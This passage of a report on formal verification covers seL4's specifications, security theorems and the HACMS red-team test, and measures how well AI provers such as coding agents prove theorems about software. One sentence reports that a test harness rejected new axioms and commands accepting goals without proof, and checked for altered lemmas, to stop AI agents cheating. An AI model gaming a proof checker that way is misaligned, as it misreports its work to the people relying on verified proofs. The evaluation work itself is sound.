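If machines did all the proving, the aS² term would disappear, leaving people with bS. In seL4, specification length is proportional to code length, so the human work would grow linearly with the code. At seL4's rate, a system with a million lines of C would need a specification of about 580,000 lines, which would take about 39 person-years to write. A large company could afford that, but someone would also have to read all 580,000 lines carefully enough to find the mistakes. The estimate of 39 person-years is probably too low, since the seL4 team had a finished design to describe.

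Klein and colleagues found it potentially worrying in 2017 that large code would have large specifications. They responded by proving further properties of the specification, such as integrity and confidentiality, which have much shorter and more standard descriptions. People can then gain confidence in the long specification without relying only on reading it. Proving these properties of the specification also takes less effort than proving them directly for the code. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a direct proof of confidentiality for the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years, against the 40.7 person-months they spent. But a short property covers only what it describes, so a confidentiality proof may well succeed even if the specification has the kernel return the wrong error message.

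In some projects, people need to define correctness only once. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a translation into Lean of all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). The company's tool automatically generated a correctness specification for each translation. AI models then produced verified translations of 97% of the statements on their own. Staff solved six very hard ones by hand in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed three person-months for the translation and 2.5 person-years for the verification.

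This is the company's own account, but the project it describes is a clear exception to the rule that human work grows with the code. It was possible because the textbook already fixed the meaning of every statement, and the translation only had to preserve it. The same could be true when a team rewrites a program in another language and wants identical behaviour. A new kernel has no original to match, so people have to decide what each part should do.

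### Modularity

Engineers usually manage complexity by dividing a system into largely independent modules. Heiser shows that this could greatly reduce proof effort if effort grows with the square of specification size. If a specification of size S is split into k modules of size S/k, each module takes effort proportional to (S/k)², and all k together take effort proportional to k × (S/k)² = S²/k. Ten modules would cut the proof effort to a tenth.

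He calls this argument vastly over-simplified. The modules will differ in size, their specifications will almost certainly add up to more than the original one, and someone has to prove that the modules work together. He still expects modularity to help with verification, as it does with most engineering.

The specification's share falls with size only for systems that cannot be divided into independent modules. If the imaginary system with a 49,000-line specification consisted of ten independent modules the size of seL4, the proof would take 110 person-years instead of 1,100, and the specification's share would return to 3%.

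Dividing a system into modules would reduce only the proof work. People would have to write at least as much specification as before, and probably more, because each module needs a precise description of what the others may assume about it. If proving took almost no effort, the main benefit of modules to specification writers would be that they could understand one part at a time.

Heiser does not think modularity would have made seL4 much easier to verify. He half-jokingly defines a microkernel as the "black gunk" left after removing all the easy bits. seL4's parts are too closely connected to separate, as the effort spent on its invariants shows. He adds that every system he has seen described as similar to seL4 but simpler or more modular had given up some generality, performance or both.

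Programs that run on top of seL4 are easier to separate. Klein and colleagues give the example of a secure access controller. At startup, the device's software had three components, which were a timer, a router manager and the controller itself. The last two exchange messages through a single channel and share no memory. The kernel keeps such components apart, so a proof about one can mostly ignore what happens inside the others. The reasoning behind microkernels is that developers deal with the interdependent code once, and later systems can reuse that work.

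In April 2025, Heiser also gave automatic provers "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon verifying a system as complex as seL4. He was writing about SMT solvers, which can handle only fairly simple specifications, and his doubt does not necessarily extend to language models that write interactive proofs in Isabelle or Lean.

### Systems with long specifications

For some systems the specification is about as long as the code, or longer. The first Rust system in Heiser's table has 600 lines of specification for 500 lines of code. In Heiser's sorting example, too, a simple program may be no longer than the five conditions it has to meet.

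CompCert, a verified C compiler, also has little proof for its size compared with seL4. A compiler's specification has to describe the meaning of both the language it reads and the language it produces. According to Blanchette and colleagues, proofs make up 44% of CompCert's text, lemma statements and supporting definitions 21%, and the compiler and the meanings of its languages together 24%. seL4's 165,000 lines of proof include lemma statements, so the fairest comparison counts both the 44% and the 21% as proof. CompCert then has about 2.7 lines of proof for each line of compiler or language definition, while seL4 has about 12 for each line of code or abstract specification.

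An AI prover saves people less work on such systems. In seL4, a line of specification took roughly as much effort as a line of proof. If the same were true of the two Rust systems, an AI that did all the proving would cut people's combined work on specification and proof by a factor of about 9 for the first and 6 for the second, compared with 34 for seL4. If people also wrote the code, the saving would be smaller.

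These savings are large, but developers usually write ordinary software without any proof. They would have to decide that a precise specification is worth writing even though it could be as long as the program. Tweag (2026), a software company, published an account by an employee with a doctorate in formal proofs who had tried this approach with a language model on one small project. The employee found the model's ability to write proofs very promising, but was not convinced that having it generate code to fit a tight specification is a good or efficient way to program.

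## What knowledge of attackers goes into a security specification

Counting lines treats every line of a specification as equally hard to write. That may be roughly true for much of seL4's abstract specification, but not for security properties, where a single line can depend on a fact about the hardware or the kernel that experts took years to notice. The seL4 security theorems are a good test case because the team published the theorems with their assumptions and gave reasons for most of those assumptions.

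### A user program that may do anything

In seL4's correctness proof, a user program may write anything to memory, including memory that belongs to other programs, and may enter the kernel by causing a fault or making a system call (a request to the kernel). Real programs have less power, but Klein and colleagues proved the kernel correct without assuming that limit.

The model already includes system calls with nonsensical arguments, and the proof has to show that the kernel handles each one as the abstract specification requires. The team therefore did not have to predict which calls attackers would try, or why. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can take over the kernel by sending it malformed requests or overflowing a buffer.

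The model covers programs but not the people who use them. In 2017 Klein and colleagues cited phishing as one danger that proofs do not address. If an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, the attacker can act with that employee's authority, and a correct kernel will allow it.

### Labels, rights and integrity

A kernel that meets its specification could still let one program interfere with another if the specification permitted this. The seL4 team ruled this out with a separate proof of integrity, which first required a description of who should have access to what. A running seL4 system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, and on ARM processors they come in 15 types. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, summarises them in an access-control policy that labels every thread and object and lists the rights each label has over the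 others. The policy can be drawn as a graph, with labels as points and rights as arrows.

Klein and colleagues explain the idea with two threads, t1 and t2, that communicate through an endpoint, a kernel object for passing messages. Thread t1 may send to the endpoint and t2 may receive from it. Thread t1 has no capability to t2 itself, which would let it change t2's status directly, but it can still change t2 by sending a message. If t2 is waiting at the endpoint, the kernel copies the message into t2's registers (the processor's working storage) and changes t2's status from blocked to running.

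Working out every indirect effect of this kind from the capabilities would be laborious. In the policy, t1 and everything that belongs to it have the label S1, t2 and its belongings have S2, and the endpoint has EP. The policy then needs only two arrows between labels: S1 may send to EP, and S2 may receive from EP. The definition of integrity fixes which changes each right permits. Some examples are:

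| Right | What the holder may change |
|---|---|
| Read | Nothing |
| Write | The contents of that page of memory |
| Send | The registers, message buffer and status of a thread waiting to receive at that endpoint |
| Reset | The endpoint's queue, by removing threads that are waiting there |
| Control | Anything about the target |

When the kernel handles a request from t1, the system moves from state s to state s′. Integrity requires that S1's rights permit every difference between s and s′. The kernel may change anything labelled S1, and it may deliver a message to t2 if t2 is waiting for one, but it may not change the rest of t2's memory. Sewell and colleagues proved that if two steps in a row each satisfy this condition, so does their combined effect, which extends the guarantee to any number of steps.

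The guarantee would be of little use if t1 could acquire new rights along the way. A companion theorem, authority confinement, rules this out by showing that if the capabilities in the system confer no more authority than the policy allows, the same is true after the next step. It applies only to well-formed policies. In the 2014 version, the running thread's label must not have control over any other label, no label may pass capabilities to a different one, and every label must have full authority over itself.

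### Confidentiality and the choice of what an attacker can observe

Klein and colleagues stated their threat model when they published the confidentiality proof in 2013. They assumed a physically protected machine with one processor and trustworthy hardware. Its software runs in partitions, isolated compartments that may communicate only as the policy allows. They also assumed that all programs that run after startup are malicious and work together. These programs know all the code and the configuration of the whole system, and they are trying to learn the contents of a partition that the policy keeps secret from them.

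In this threat model, every attacker has the same goal. The model leaves out who the attackers are, how patient they are and what they would do with the secret.

Confidentiality is harder to define than integrity. To check integrity, one can compare the system before and after a step and see what has changed. This comparison is not enough to check confidentiality, because reading data does not change it. Suppose partition A's memory contains the number 7 after a step. To find out whether the 7 depends on a secret in partition B, we have to imagine running the same step again with a different secret in B. If A still ends up with 7, that number reveals nothing about the secret. If A ends up with 8, information has leaked.

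The formal definition makes this comparison for every possible pair of starting states. Write s ∼<sub>P</sub> t when states s and t agree on everything that partition P can observe. Let Q be the partition that is currently running, and take any two states s and t that the system can reach, such that:

- s ∼<sub>P</sub> t;
- s and t agree on the scheduler's own data;
- if the policy lets information flow from Q to P, then also s ∼<sub>Q</sub> t.

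If the system runs for one step from each state and reaches s′ and t′, confidentiality requires that s′ ∼<sub>P</sub> t′. The two starting states may differ in every other respect, so P's view after the step cannot depend on anything the policy does not allow P to observe.

Someone has to decide what P can observe. Klein and colleagues included all the memory that P has the right to read, and anything the kernel reads during a system call and then reveals to P in the result. They also had to account for what P can learn by sending. A program that sends to a synchronous endpoint waits until the receiver is ready, so it learns something about the receiver even though it has only sent a message. The integrity proof needed only one kind of send, but for confidentiality the team separated sends that wait from sends that don't.

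Deciding what partitions may know about time was harder. seL4's partition scheduler follows a fixed timetable, so every partition can work out how many timer ticks have passed, and the team decided to allow this. They left finer measurements of time out of the model. Programs share the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data, so a program that can time its own memory accesses precisely may be able to learn which data another program has used recently. The confidentiality theorem does not cover such leaks. The seL4 project states that its hardware model does not capture every information channel, and that the theorem's conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

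### What people had to know to state the assumptions

Klein and colleagues give three reasons why attackers have broken systems with published security proofs: the proof contained a mistake, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property did not mean what its authors thought. A proof checker catches mistakes in the proof, but people have to judge the assumptions and the property. Judging them for seL4's confidentiality theorem took detailed technical knowledge.

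| Assumption | How it enters the proof | What a person had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Devices do not use direct memory access | The hardware model leaves it out | Some devices can read and write memory without going through the processor |
| Only the timer can interrupt the processor | A formal condition on the starting state | seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's |
| No partition can destroy an object that it shares with another | A formal condition on the starting state | seL4 deletes an object along with the last capability to it, which other partitions may be able to detect |
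| Programs get information only from registers and memory they may read | The model of user programs | Which parts of the processor could hold data left over from another partition |
| Caches and precise timing are outside the theorem | The hardware model leaves them out | Programs that share a cache can affect each other's speed |

These assumptions restrict how people can use the kernel. Drivers, the programs that operate devices, have to keep checking whether a device needs attention, because the device cannot interrupt them. Whoever sets up the system also has to store a spare copy, where no partition can reach it, of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, so that no partition deletes the last copy. Klein and colleagues regard both restrictions as common in high-security systems.

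The fourth assumption in the table can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose developers adapt seL4 to a new processor with extra registers and forget to clear them when the kernel switches between partitions. One partition could then leave a secret in those registers for the next to read. Klein and colleagues say the proof might still hold, because the model would not include the extra registers.

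All five assumptions come from knowledge of hardware and of seL4's interface, and none depends on what attackers want. But someone also has to ask whether a program could use an ordinary feature, such as deleting an object, to send a signal. That takes knowledge of how attacks work, which security researchers have built up by studying and carrying out attacks. It does not require predicting what any particular attacker will do.

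Knowledge of attackers' aims and resources matters when complete protection is impractical. Developers can reduce timing leaks by clearing the caches at every switch, dividing the caches between partitions, or refusing system calls near the end of a partition's turn, but these measures generally slow the system down. Klein and colleagues argue that developers cannot remove every timing channel on modern commodity hardware, and can at best slow the leak to a degree that suits the risks of a particular deployment. Someone then has to judge how valuable the secret is and how much effort an attacker would spend on it. That judgement affects the choice of defences but is not part of the theorem.

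The seL4 team avoided such judgements for everything inside the model by assuming the worst. This works well as long as the resulting restrictions are tolerable, and it keeps human psychology out of the formal text.

### Short definitions that took years of knowledge

The definition of a well-formed policy in the paper by Sewell and colleagues is seven lines long. Writing it would take less than an hour at the pace at which the seL4 team wrote its abstract specification.

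Each line depends on the details of seL4, however. The ban on passing capabilities between labels, for example, exists because a sender in seL4 could place any capability it liked in the receiver's storage, which would let it take capabilities away from the receiver later. A program might reasonably want to give another program access to something, and Sewell and colleagues thought that a receiver might be able to organise its storage to make this safe, but they knew of no use that would justify the complexity.

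The list of rights also includes Reset as a separate right, because even a capability that carries no other rights to an endpoint can sometimes reset it. A thread that has started sending a message and is waiting for a receiver has authority of its own, because the kernel, to save time, does not recheck the thread's capability when the message goes through. An author who overlooked this would describe a system with less authority than the real one.

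The team also needed several attempts to find the right form for the definitions. It had twice tried to prove that seL4 follows take-grant, an older model of how authority spreads. Both attempts ran into difficulties because one seL4 system call does the work of several take-grant steps, and the conditions for those steps could fail partway through the call. The team solved the problem by comparing the system with a fixed policy.

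The confidentiality theorem is just as short, with four conditions and one conclusion on two lines. Its proof has 27,756 lines, so counting only the theorem would give an enormous proof-to-specification ratio. By Matichuk's measure, though, the theorem depends on more than a thousand definitions, most of which probably describe the kernel. The condition about shared objects is a single short name in the theorem, but the team did not realise it was necessary until they were working on the proof.

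The length of a security specification is a poor guide to how much work people would still have to do if a machine did the proving. seL4's security definitions are short enough to copy out in an afternoon, but writing them for a different kernel would require people who know that kernel as well as the seL4 team knew theirs.

### A policy for each deployment

The seL4 theorems hold for every well-formed policy, so the team can prove them once for many systems. Each system's builders still have to write the policy.

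One example is the secure access controller, which Klein and colleagues used to illustrate a modular system. The device connects one terminal to either of two networks, A and B, which hold information at different classification levels, and it must prevent information from flowing between them. Its software includes a timer, a controller that takes the user's instructions, a router, and a router manager. The router is a large, untrusted copy of Linux. The small router manager deletes the old router and starts a new one whenever the user switches networks.

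Sewell and colleagues draw a slightly simplified policy for this device with only twelve labels. Nearly all the knowledge in it is about the device's purpose. The designers had to know that A and B must stay separate, that nobody could verify a whole copy of Linux, and that the router should therefore never have access to both networks during its lifetime. A careless designer could give the router access to both networks and the policy would still be well-formed. The kernel would enforce that policy correctly, and secrets could pass from one network to the other.

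The router manager needs access to everything, so the policy is not well-formed when the manager is running. The integrity theorem then does not apply, and someone has to prove separately that the manager does not misuse its access. Sewell and colleagues suggest using the theorem to limit what the timer, the controller and the router can do, and a proof about the manager's own code to cover the steps in between.

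The builders also have to ensure that the running system matches the policy. They can use capDL to describe the objects and capabilities that should exist at startup, and a startup program then creates them. Klein and colleagues proved that the program's design produces the described state, though in 2014 they had not yet proved the same for its C code. A tool can generate the capDL description from a diagram of components and check it against the policy. This removes much of the clerical work, but people still have to decide which components to trust and which ones may communicate.

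### The HACMS test

A verified system could still fail through its policy, its hardware or its other trusted assumptions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified systems against skilled attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The programme's vehicles included a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. When the programme began, its Red Team, which played the attackers, could take over the vehicles remotely. Researchers then used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the quadcopter's software, according to DARPA (2025).

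Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes a mission-control computer on which seL4 ran two partitions. One contained the security-critical code, including the code that communicated with the ground station and the flight-control computer. The other contained a copy of Linux with the vehicle's camera software, and the Red Team installed its own code there. Klein and colleagues report that the Red Team had root access (full administrative control) to the Linux virtual machine on the helicopter, as if it had already broken in from outside. The team could not escape from the partition or disrupt the rest of the system, though it had successfully attacked the original versions of the vehicles.

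This was a fair test of the user model because the Red Team could run anything inside Linux, as the model assumes. The policy gave the Linux partition too few rights to do damage. The test also covered things the proofs leave out, such as the hardware, the assembly code and the configuration of a real vehicle. Klein and colleagues say the result does not prove the system secure, but they take it as a sign that their scenario was realistic.

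At the end of the programme, the Red Team tried to hack the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and failed. In April 2025 DARPA wrote that nobody had yet hacked the system successfully. This is DARPA's account of its own programme, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many capable people have tried. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later attacked the quadcopter, which the organisers had made unable to fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that they could do anything they wanted to the camera software but could not get from there to the vehicle's controls.

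The result cannot be credited to the kernel alone, because the researchers also replaced much of the other software and changed how the parts fitted together. They did not prove that the complete system was secure. In *Formally verified software in the real world*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues present the work as evidence that a verified kernel and a careful architecture can make a system highly resistant to attack "even without formal proof of its overall security".

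The Red Team's failure to disrupt the vehicle is evidence about integrity and the architecture. It is much weaker evidence about confidentiality, because a program can learn a secret by timing its own memory accesses without breaking out of its partition or disturbing anything else.

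## How well AI systems prove theorems about real software

The savings calculated so far assume that a machine does all the proving, but most published tests cover only part of that job. In these tests, an AI system is given a lemma that a person has already stated, usually along with the lemmas it depends on, and is scored on how often it finds a proof. A real project also needs someone to think of those lemmas and invariants, and to keep thousands of them consistent with the code until the main theorem is complete. Stoskopf (2026), in *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, similarly distinguishes proving an isolated theorem, which most benchmarks test, from formalising a whole text.

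### The proving loop

An AI prover works in a loop with a proof assistant. A small seL4 lemma called same_object_as_commute is a good example, and the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved it. The lemma states that if one capability refers to the same object as another, the reverse also holds. This sounds too obvious to need a proof, but there are many kinds of capability, and the proof has to cover them all. The loop works as follows:

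1. Isabelle reports the proof state, which consists of the goals that remain and the assumptions available. The system passes this to a small language model, which proposes 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle runs each step. Many fail, most often because the model cited a lemma that doesn't exist. The system tries to rescue these steps by substituting real lemmas with similar names, or by keeping the lemmas and changing the tactic.
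3. Each step that runs leaves a new proof state. Automatic tools discard duplicates and any state for which they find a counterexample.
4. The system ranks the remaining states by the probability the model gave to the steps leading there, and continues from the best ones.
5. If the search fails, the system passes the 16 most promising states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that tries several automatic theorem provers.

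For the symmetry lemma, the search tried seven ways to break up the goal and selected a case split on the kind of one of the two capabilities. Isabelle's simplifier left eight cases, and Sledgehammer proved each with a single line. The seL4 team's own proof is shorter and uses a different approach.

The filtering in step 3 matters because the model makes many bad suggestions. For one basic lemma about arithmetic overflow, it proposed 8,445 proof steps, and the filters removed almost three quarters of the resulting states.

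Newer systems leave most of these decisions to the model. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could read the project's files and choose its own approach. After each failed attempt, their program returned the failing step and the open goal, and the agent could try again up to 30 times. To limit cheating, the program also rejected new axioms and commands that accept a goal without proof, and checked that the agent had not dropped or altered the lemma.

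### Results on seL4

Researchers have tested several AI systems on seL4's proofs, and the table below compares four of them. Selene, an early attempt, prompted GPT-4 with a few examples. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* introduced AutoReal in February 2026, and the tree search described above followed in March. In April, *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that searches for earlier proofs whose steps had a similar structure and shows them to the model as templates.

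| System | Model | Test theorems | Solved | What the developers held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4 | 340, sampled | 27.06% | No training on seL4 |
| AutoReal | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters, trained further on seL4 | All 660 in ten theory files, one from each part of the proof | 51.67% | The proofs of the 660 theorems |
| Tree search | Mistral, 7 billion parameters, trained further on seL4 | About 2,800 | 77.6% | The test theorems and, for one group, every theorem in the same sections of the project |
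| PROMISE | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 200, at two levels of difficulty | 56.5% | No training on seL4; only the target theorem left out of the search for similar proofs |
| PROMISE | GPT-3.5-turbo | The same 200 | 62.5% | As above |
| PROMISE | GPT-4.1 | The same 200 | 51.0% | As above |

The developers tested their systems on different theorems and under different conditions, which may account for some of the apparent rapid progress in their scores. Selene, for example, solved 5.6% of theorems when the team behind the tree search ran it on their own set with GPT-4o. It solved 38.5% when Ahn and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description and ran it on their set with GPT-4.1 and five attempts per theorem.

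AutoReal received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used, to test proof writing separately from the search for relevant facts. This made the task easier. On 105 theorems about invariants, the trained model solved 57 with this help and 24 without it. AutoReal solved 52% of the 660 theorems with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37% with five. Its success rate ranged from 72% on theorems about the capDL interface to 28% on those linking the C code to the executable specification.

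The highest of these scores is 77.6%, though the tree search team's separate counts of 2,167 solved and 692 unsolved theorems imply about 76%. Sledgehammer solved 40.3% without a language model, so the model and search together solved roughly twice as many theorems as existing automation. An earlier system, FVEL, trained a model of the same size to write whole proofs in one go and solved only 7.8% of these theorems. Most of the improvement over FVEL came from working one step at a time with the checker.

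The share of theorems proved is the wrong measure of how much human labour an AI could save, because most seL4 theorems have short proofs. The theorems that the tree search solved account for only 36% of the lines of human proof in the test. It solved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. Since effort on seL4 grew roughly in proportion to proof length, the search would have saved about four of the eleven person-years and left seven for people. Even that estimate assumes that people could easily fill in the proofs the search missed, and the refinement proof is incomplete until someone has proved every lemma it needs.

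Of the 451 failed searches whose depth the team recorded, only 17 stopped within the first ten steps. The others got further, then ran out of budget on goals that Sledgehammer couldn't close either. The team suggests having a larger model plan the proof and smaller ones fill in the steps.

None of these scores comes from a coding agent built on a frontier model of 2026. The tree search team did ask GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist). Both models failed, even after several rounds of error messages, although the human proof has only three steps. They recognised the seL4 setting but misused its main tactic and cited lemmas that don't exist. However, this was one lemma, and neither model could explore the project's files as a coding agent would.

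### Coding agents on other software proofs

Frontier agents have done much better elsewhere. Kan and colleagues tested a Claude Opus 4.7 agent mainly on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory, whose proofs are among the hardest in software verification. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and all 217 in a safety proof of parts of Rust's standard library. It also proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet ported to Lean, and all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, of which earlier language-model provers had proved about one in eight.

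In *ProofCoder* (November 2026), Afonso, Lynce and colleagues tested an agent on 280 lemmas from annotated C programs and Linux kernel functions. With GPT-6 Sol, the agent proved 60% of both groups, while an earlier agent, AutoRocq, proved 47% with the same model. Nobody had written proofs for the lemmas beforehand, so some may be unprovable.

One of their examples shows how an agent uses the checker's feedback. A loop invariant guarantees that every array element before position i fits in 32 bits, and the lemma claims this for any position up to and including i. The agent first applied the invariant directly, but Rocq then required a proof that the position was strictly before i, which is not always true. The agent then split the proof into positions before i and position i itself, and proved the second case using another available fact. AutoRocq also found the split, but it struggled with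 the second case and ran out of budget.

These proofs cost very little. Afonso and colleagues paid an average of 8 cents per lemma for the C programs and 18 cents for the kernel functions. The tree search cost about $4.10 per theorem with commercial models. Ahn and colleagues counted about 67,000 theorems and lemmas in seL4's proof repository, so one attempt at each would cost about $12,000 at 18 cents or $274,000 at $4.10. The original kernel and proof cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line of code. The comparison is crude, because the repository has grown since 2009 and many attempts would fail, but computing costs are unlikely to prevent anyone from using AI provers.

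### Passing tests and passing proofs

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a Stanford-led group including Amrollahi and Karimi found a large gap between writing working code and proving it correct. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 formal specifications of small functions from two Lean benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. Each model wrote the code and, if it passed the benchmark's tests, had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it incorrect.

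| Benchmark and model | Functions | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Opus 4.6 | 189 | 142 | 29 | 0 |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 189 | 136 | 35 | 0 |
| VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | 153 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 153 | 44 | 1 | 0 |

Amrollahi and colleagues think the code that passed the tests but was proved neither correct nor incorrect was more likely correct, and that the models could not prove it, though they did not measure how often tests accept bad code. So the table does not show that most of the code was wrong. A developer who asked one of these models for verified code would usually have received working code without a proof.

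The set-up probably widened the gap, because the models could write only about 4,000 tokens per attempt and had no tools for exploring definitions or testing partial proofs. The group also tested successive models on 20 Verina tasks, with ten proof attempts each, and even Opus 4.7 passed the tests on far more tasks than it proved. Kan and colleagues got a complete score on much harder material with the same model. Their agent had better tools, but it also worked in a mature library where people had already stated the supporting lemmas. A newly written function has no such library, so the model has to invent any helper lemmas itself. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes verified code generation as far less explored than proving mathematical theorems.

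### Proofs in the training data

Another possible explanation for Kan and colleagues' perfect scores is that the model had seen the answers. Most of those Iris proofs are public, and even the lemmas missing from the Lean version had public proofs in Rocq. Galois, a company that works on formal methods, warns in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* that public benchmarks quickly stop measuring reasoning and start measuring recall, and calls for hidden test sets. seL4's proofs are also public, so results on them could have the same problem.

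Memorizing proofs during general training seems to explain very little of the small models' success on seL4. Before further training, Mistral proved none of the theorems even with the tree search, and Qwen2.5-Coder proved one of the 105 theorems about invariants. A model that had memorized the proofs would have done better.

Further training on seL4 could still have exposed the models to the answers. AutoReal's developers found that 94% of its successful proofs differed from the human ones. The tree search team found that its proofs became less similar to the human ones as they got longer, whereas memorised proofs should stay similar at any length. These checks are good evidence against word-for-word copying, but weaker evidence that the models had not learned the answer from a closely related lemma.

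Closely related lemmas are common in seL4. When PROMISE tried to prove that a kernel call preserves the invariants, its search found a lemma with the same two-line proof and almost the same statement, differing only in the type of state it covers. Ahn and colleagues excluded the target theorem from the search, so their rules allowed this. A random split of seL4's theorems into training and test sets separates many such pairs. The tree search solved 80% and 89% of theorems in its two random test groups, but 70% in the group from sections missing from the training data. Some of that drop may be because those theorems were harder.

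Whether this counts as inflation depends on how the score is used. Someone extending seL4 has all its existing proofs, so a prover that adapts a neighbouring proof is useful. A team starting a new kernel has no neighbouring proofs at first, so the 70% is a better guide for them, though still optimistic because even those unseen sections use seL4's libraries and style. The frontier results least open to this objection are those where no proof existed to memorise, such as the results on Afonso and colleagues' C programs and the kernel proof described below.

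### Finding lemmas and invariants

The seL4 team spent about 6.4 person-years on invariants, and the tests on seL4 don't measure whether a machine could have found them. Every system was given the statement to prove and, in most cases, the supporting lemmas. AutoReal's developers say that finding the right definitions and lemmas without help is difficult for both language models and people. Afonso and colleagues' agent proved that loop invariants hold, but the invariants were already written into the programs. Galois says models still struggle with invariants, breaking problems down and repairing proofs.

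The checker also helps less when the prover has to propose its own invariants. A failed proof may mean that the invariant is false, too weak or merely hard to prove, whereas with a given lemma that is known to be true, the fault is in the proof.

There is some evidence of small-scale invention. The seL4 team has a one-line proof, using lemmas written for the purpose, that part of the kernel's memory-fault handling preserves any given condition. The tree search built a 29-step proof without those lemmas. At four points, the model proposed a new condition that had to hold partway through, and without these conditions the proof would have become unmanageable. Finding invariants requires the same kind of thinking, but each of these conditions had to hold at only one point in one function, whereas every operation in the kernel must preserve an seL4 invariant.

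### Whole systems

*Pre-QED* (2026) observes that work on AI agents mostly concerns how to prove a given specification. In autumn 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT published a much more ambitious project, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, in which they used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. Like seL4, xv6 has several thousand lines of code (6,657 lines of C and assembly).

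The proof covers parts of the system that seL4's 2009 proof assumed to be correct. It starts from the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and it includes the startup code and the assembly. It also covers several processor cores running at once, a disk that writes to memory directly, and power failures at any moment. The main theorem restricts what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may output only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors.

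The project took 102 days, including developing a new framework based on Iris, and produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is 240 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. People did not have to read the proof, because Rocq checked it. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel, and one in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The project therefore shows that agents can help find the intermediate statements as well as prove them, but it doesn't show how much of that they could do without expert direction.

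If both authors worked on all 102 days and nobody else did a substantial amount, the human effort was at most roughly 204 person-days, or a little under one person-year at 220 working days a year. seL4's correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, including the tools. An earlier estimate for a kernel like seL4 left people with 9.1 person-years of work if they still had to deal with the invariants. The xv6 result suggests that this estimate is much too high when people design the structure and agents carry it out. However, the result comes from two experts who had verified file systems before, so a less experienced team should expect to need longer.

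The xv6 and seL4 proofs establish different things. Unlike seL4's abstract specification, the xv6 theorem does not describe everything each system call should do, although it would not hold if the kernel handled the console programs wrongly. It does include one security property, which is that an unverified program run in a sandbox cannot modify files except those it inherited access to. The proof does not yet cover confidentiality, which took the seL4 team much longer to prove than integrity. It also does not show that the system ever responds, but according to the xv6 paper, running the system is enough to see that it does.

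Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports handing proving over to AI even more completely. In five weeks, using ordinary consumer AI subscriptions, he directed a small group of agents to produce application code, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor design that he sent for manufacture. No person reviewed any proof, and he focused on the statements, the designs and disputed decisions. This is close to the proposed division of labour, but it is one researcher's account of his own project and needs independent checking.

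Other practitioners describe a similar change. In *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, the developers of F*, a programming language for writing code together with its proofs, say that since late 2025 agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. Galois' earlier post, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed a human "project manager". The evidence from xv6 suggests that it still needs one, but that one person can now direct far more proving.

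### Keeping proofs up to date

A verified system needs new proof work whenever its code changes. For seL4's reply capabilities, that work took about a person-year. AutoReal's developers therefore see proof maintenance as another use for AI provers. Maintenance suits them well because most of a broken proof is usually still correct, and the proof assistant reports where it fails.

In Afonso and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent normally kept the part of a proof that worked and rewrote only what came after it. When they made it start again after every error, it solved 81 of the 200 lemmas from C programs instead of 120, and 24 of the 80 kernel lemmas instead of 48. This is some indirect evidence that reusing old proofs helps when a program changes, but the experiments didn't test that, because the errors were in the agent's own unfinished proofs.

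In a larger example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their entire xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. They had to redo the proof in a different logical language, but the statements stayed essentially the same. Changing the kernel could be harder, because a new feature may make some old invariants false, as reply capabilities did in seL4. The agent would then have to find new invariants as well as repair the proofs.

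People who maintain a machine-written proof may also need to understand it. AutoReal writes an explanation next to each step. Its developers checked the explanations in all 341 successful proofs and found only ten inaccurate ones, besides 84 wrong explanations of the command that ends a proof. Those proofs averaged only about six methods and lemmas each. Reading explanations would be much less practical for a proof of 1.6 million lines, so maintainers of a system like xv6 will probably depend on agents to keep its proof working.

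## Whether a prover can work without a model of people

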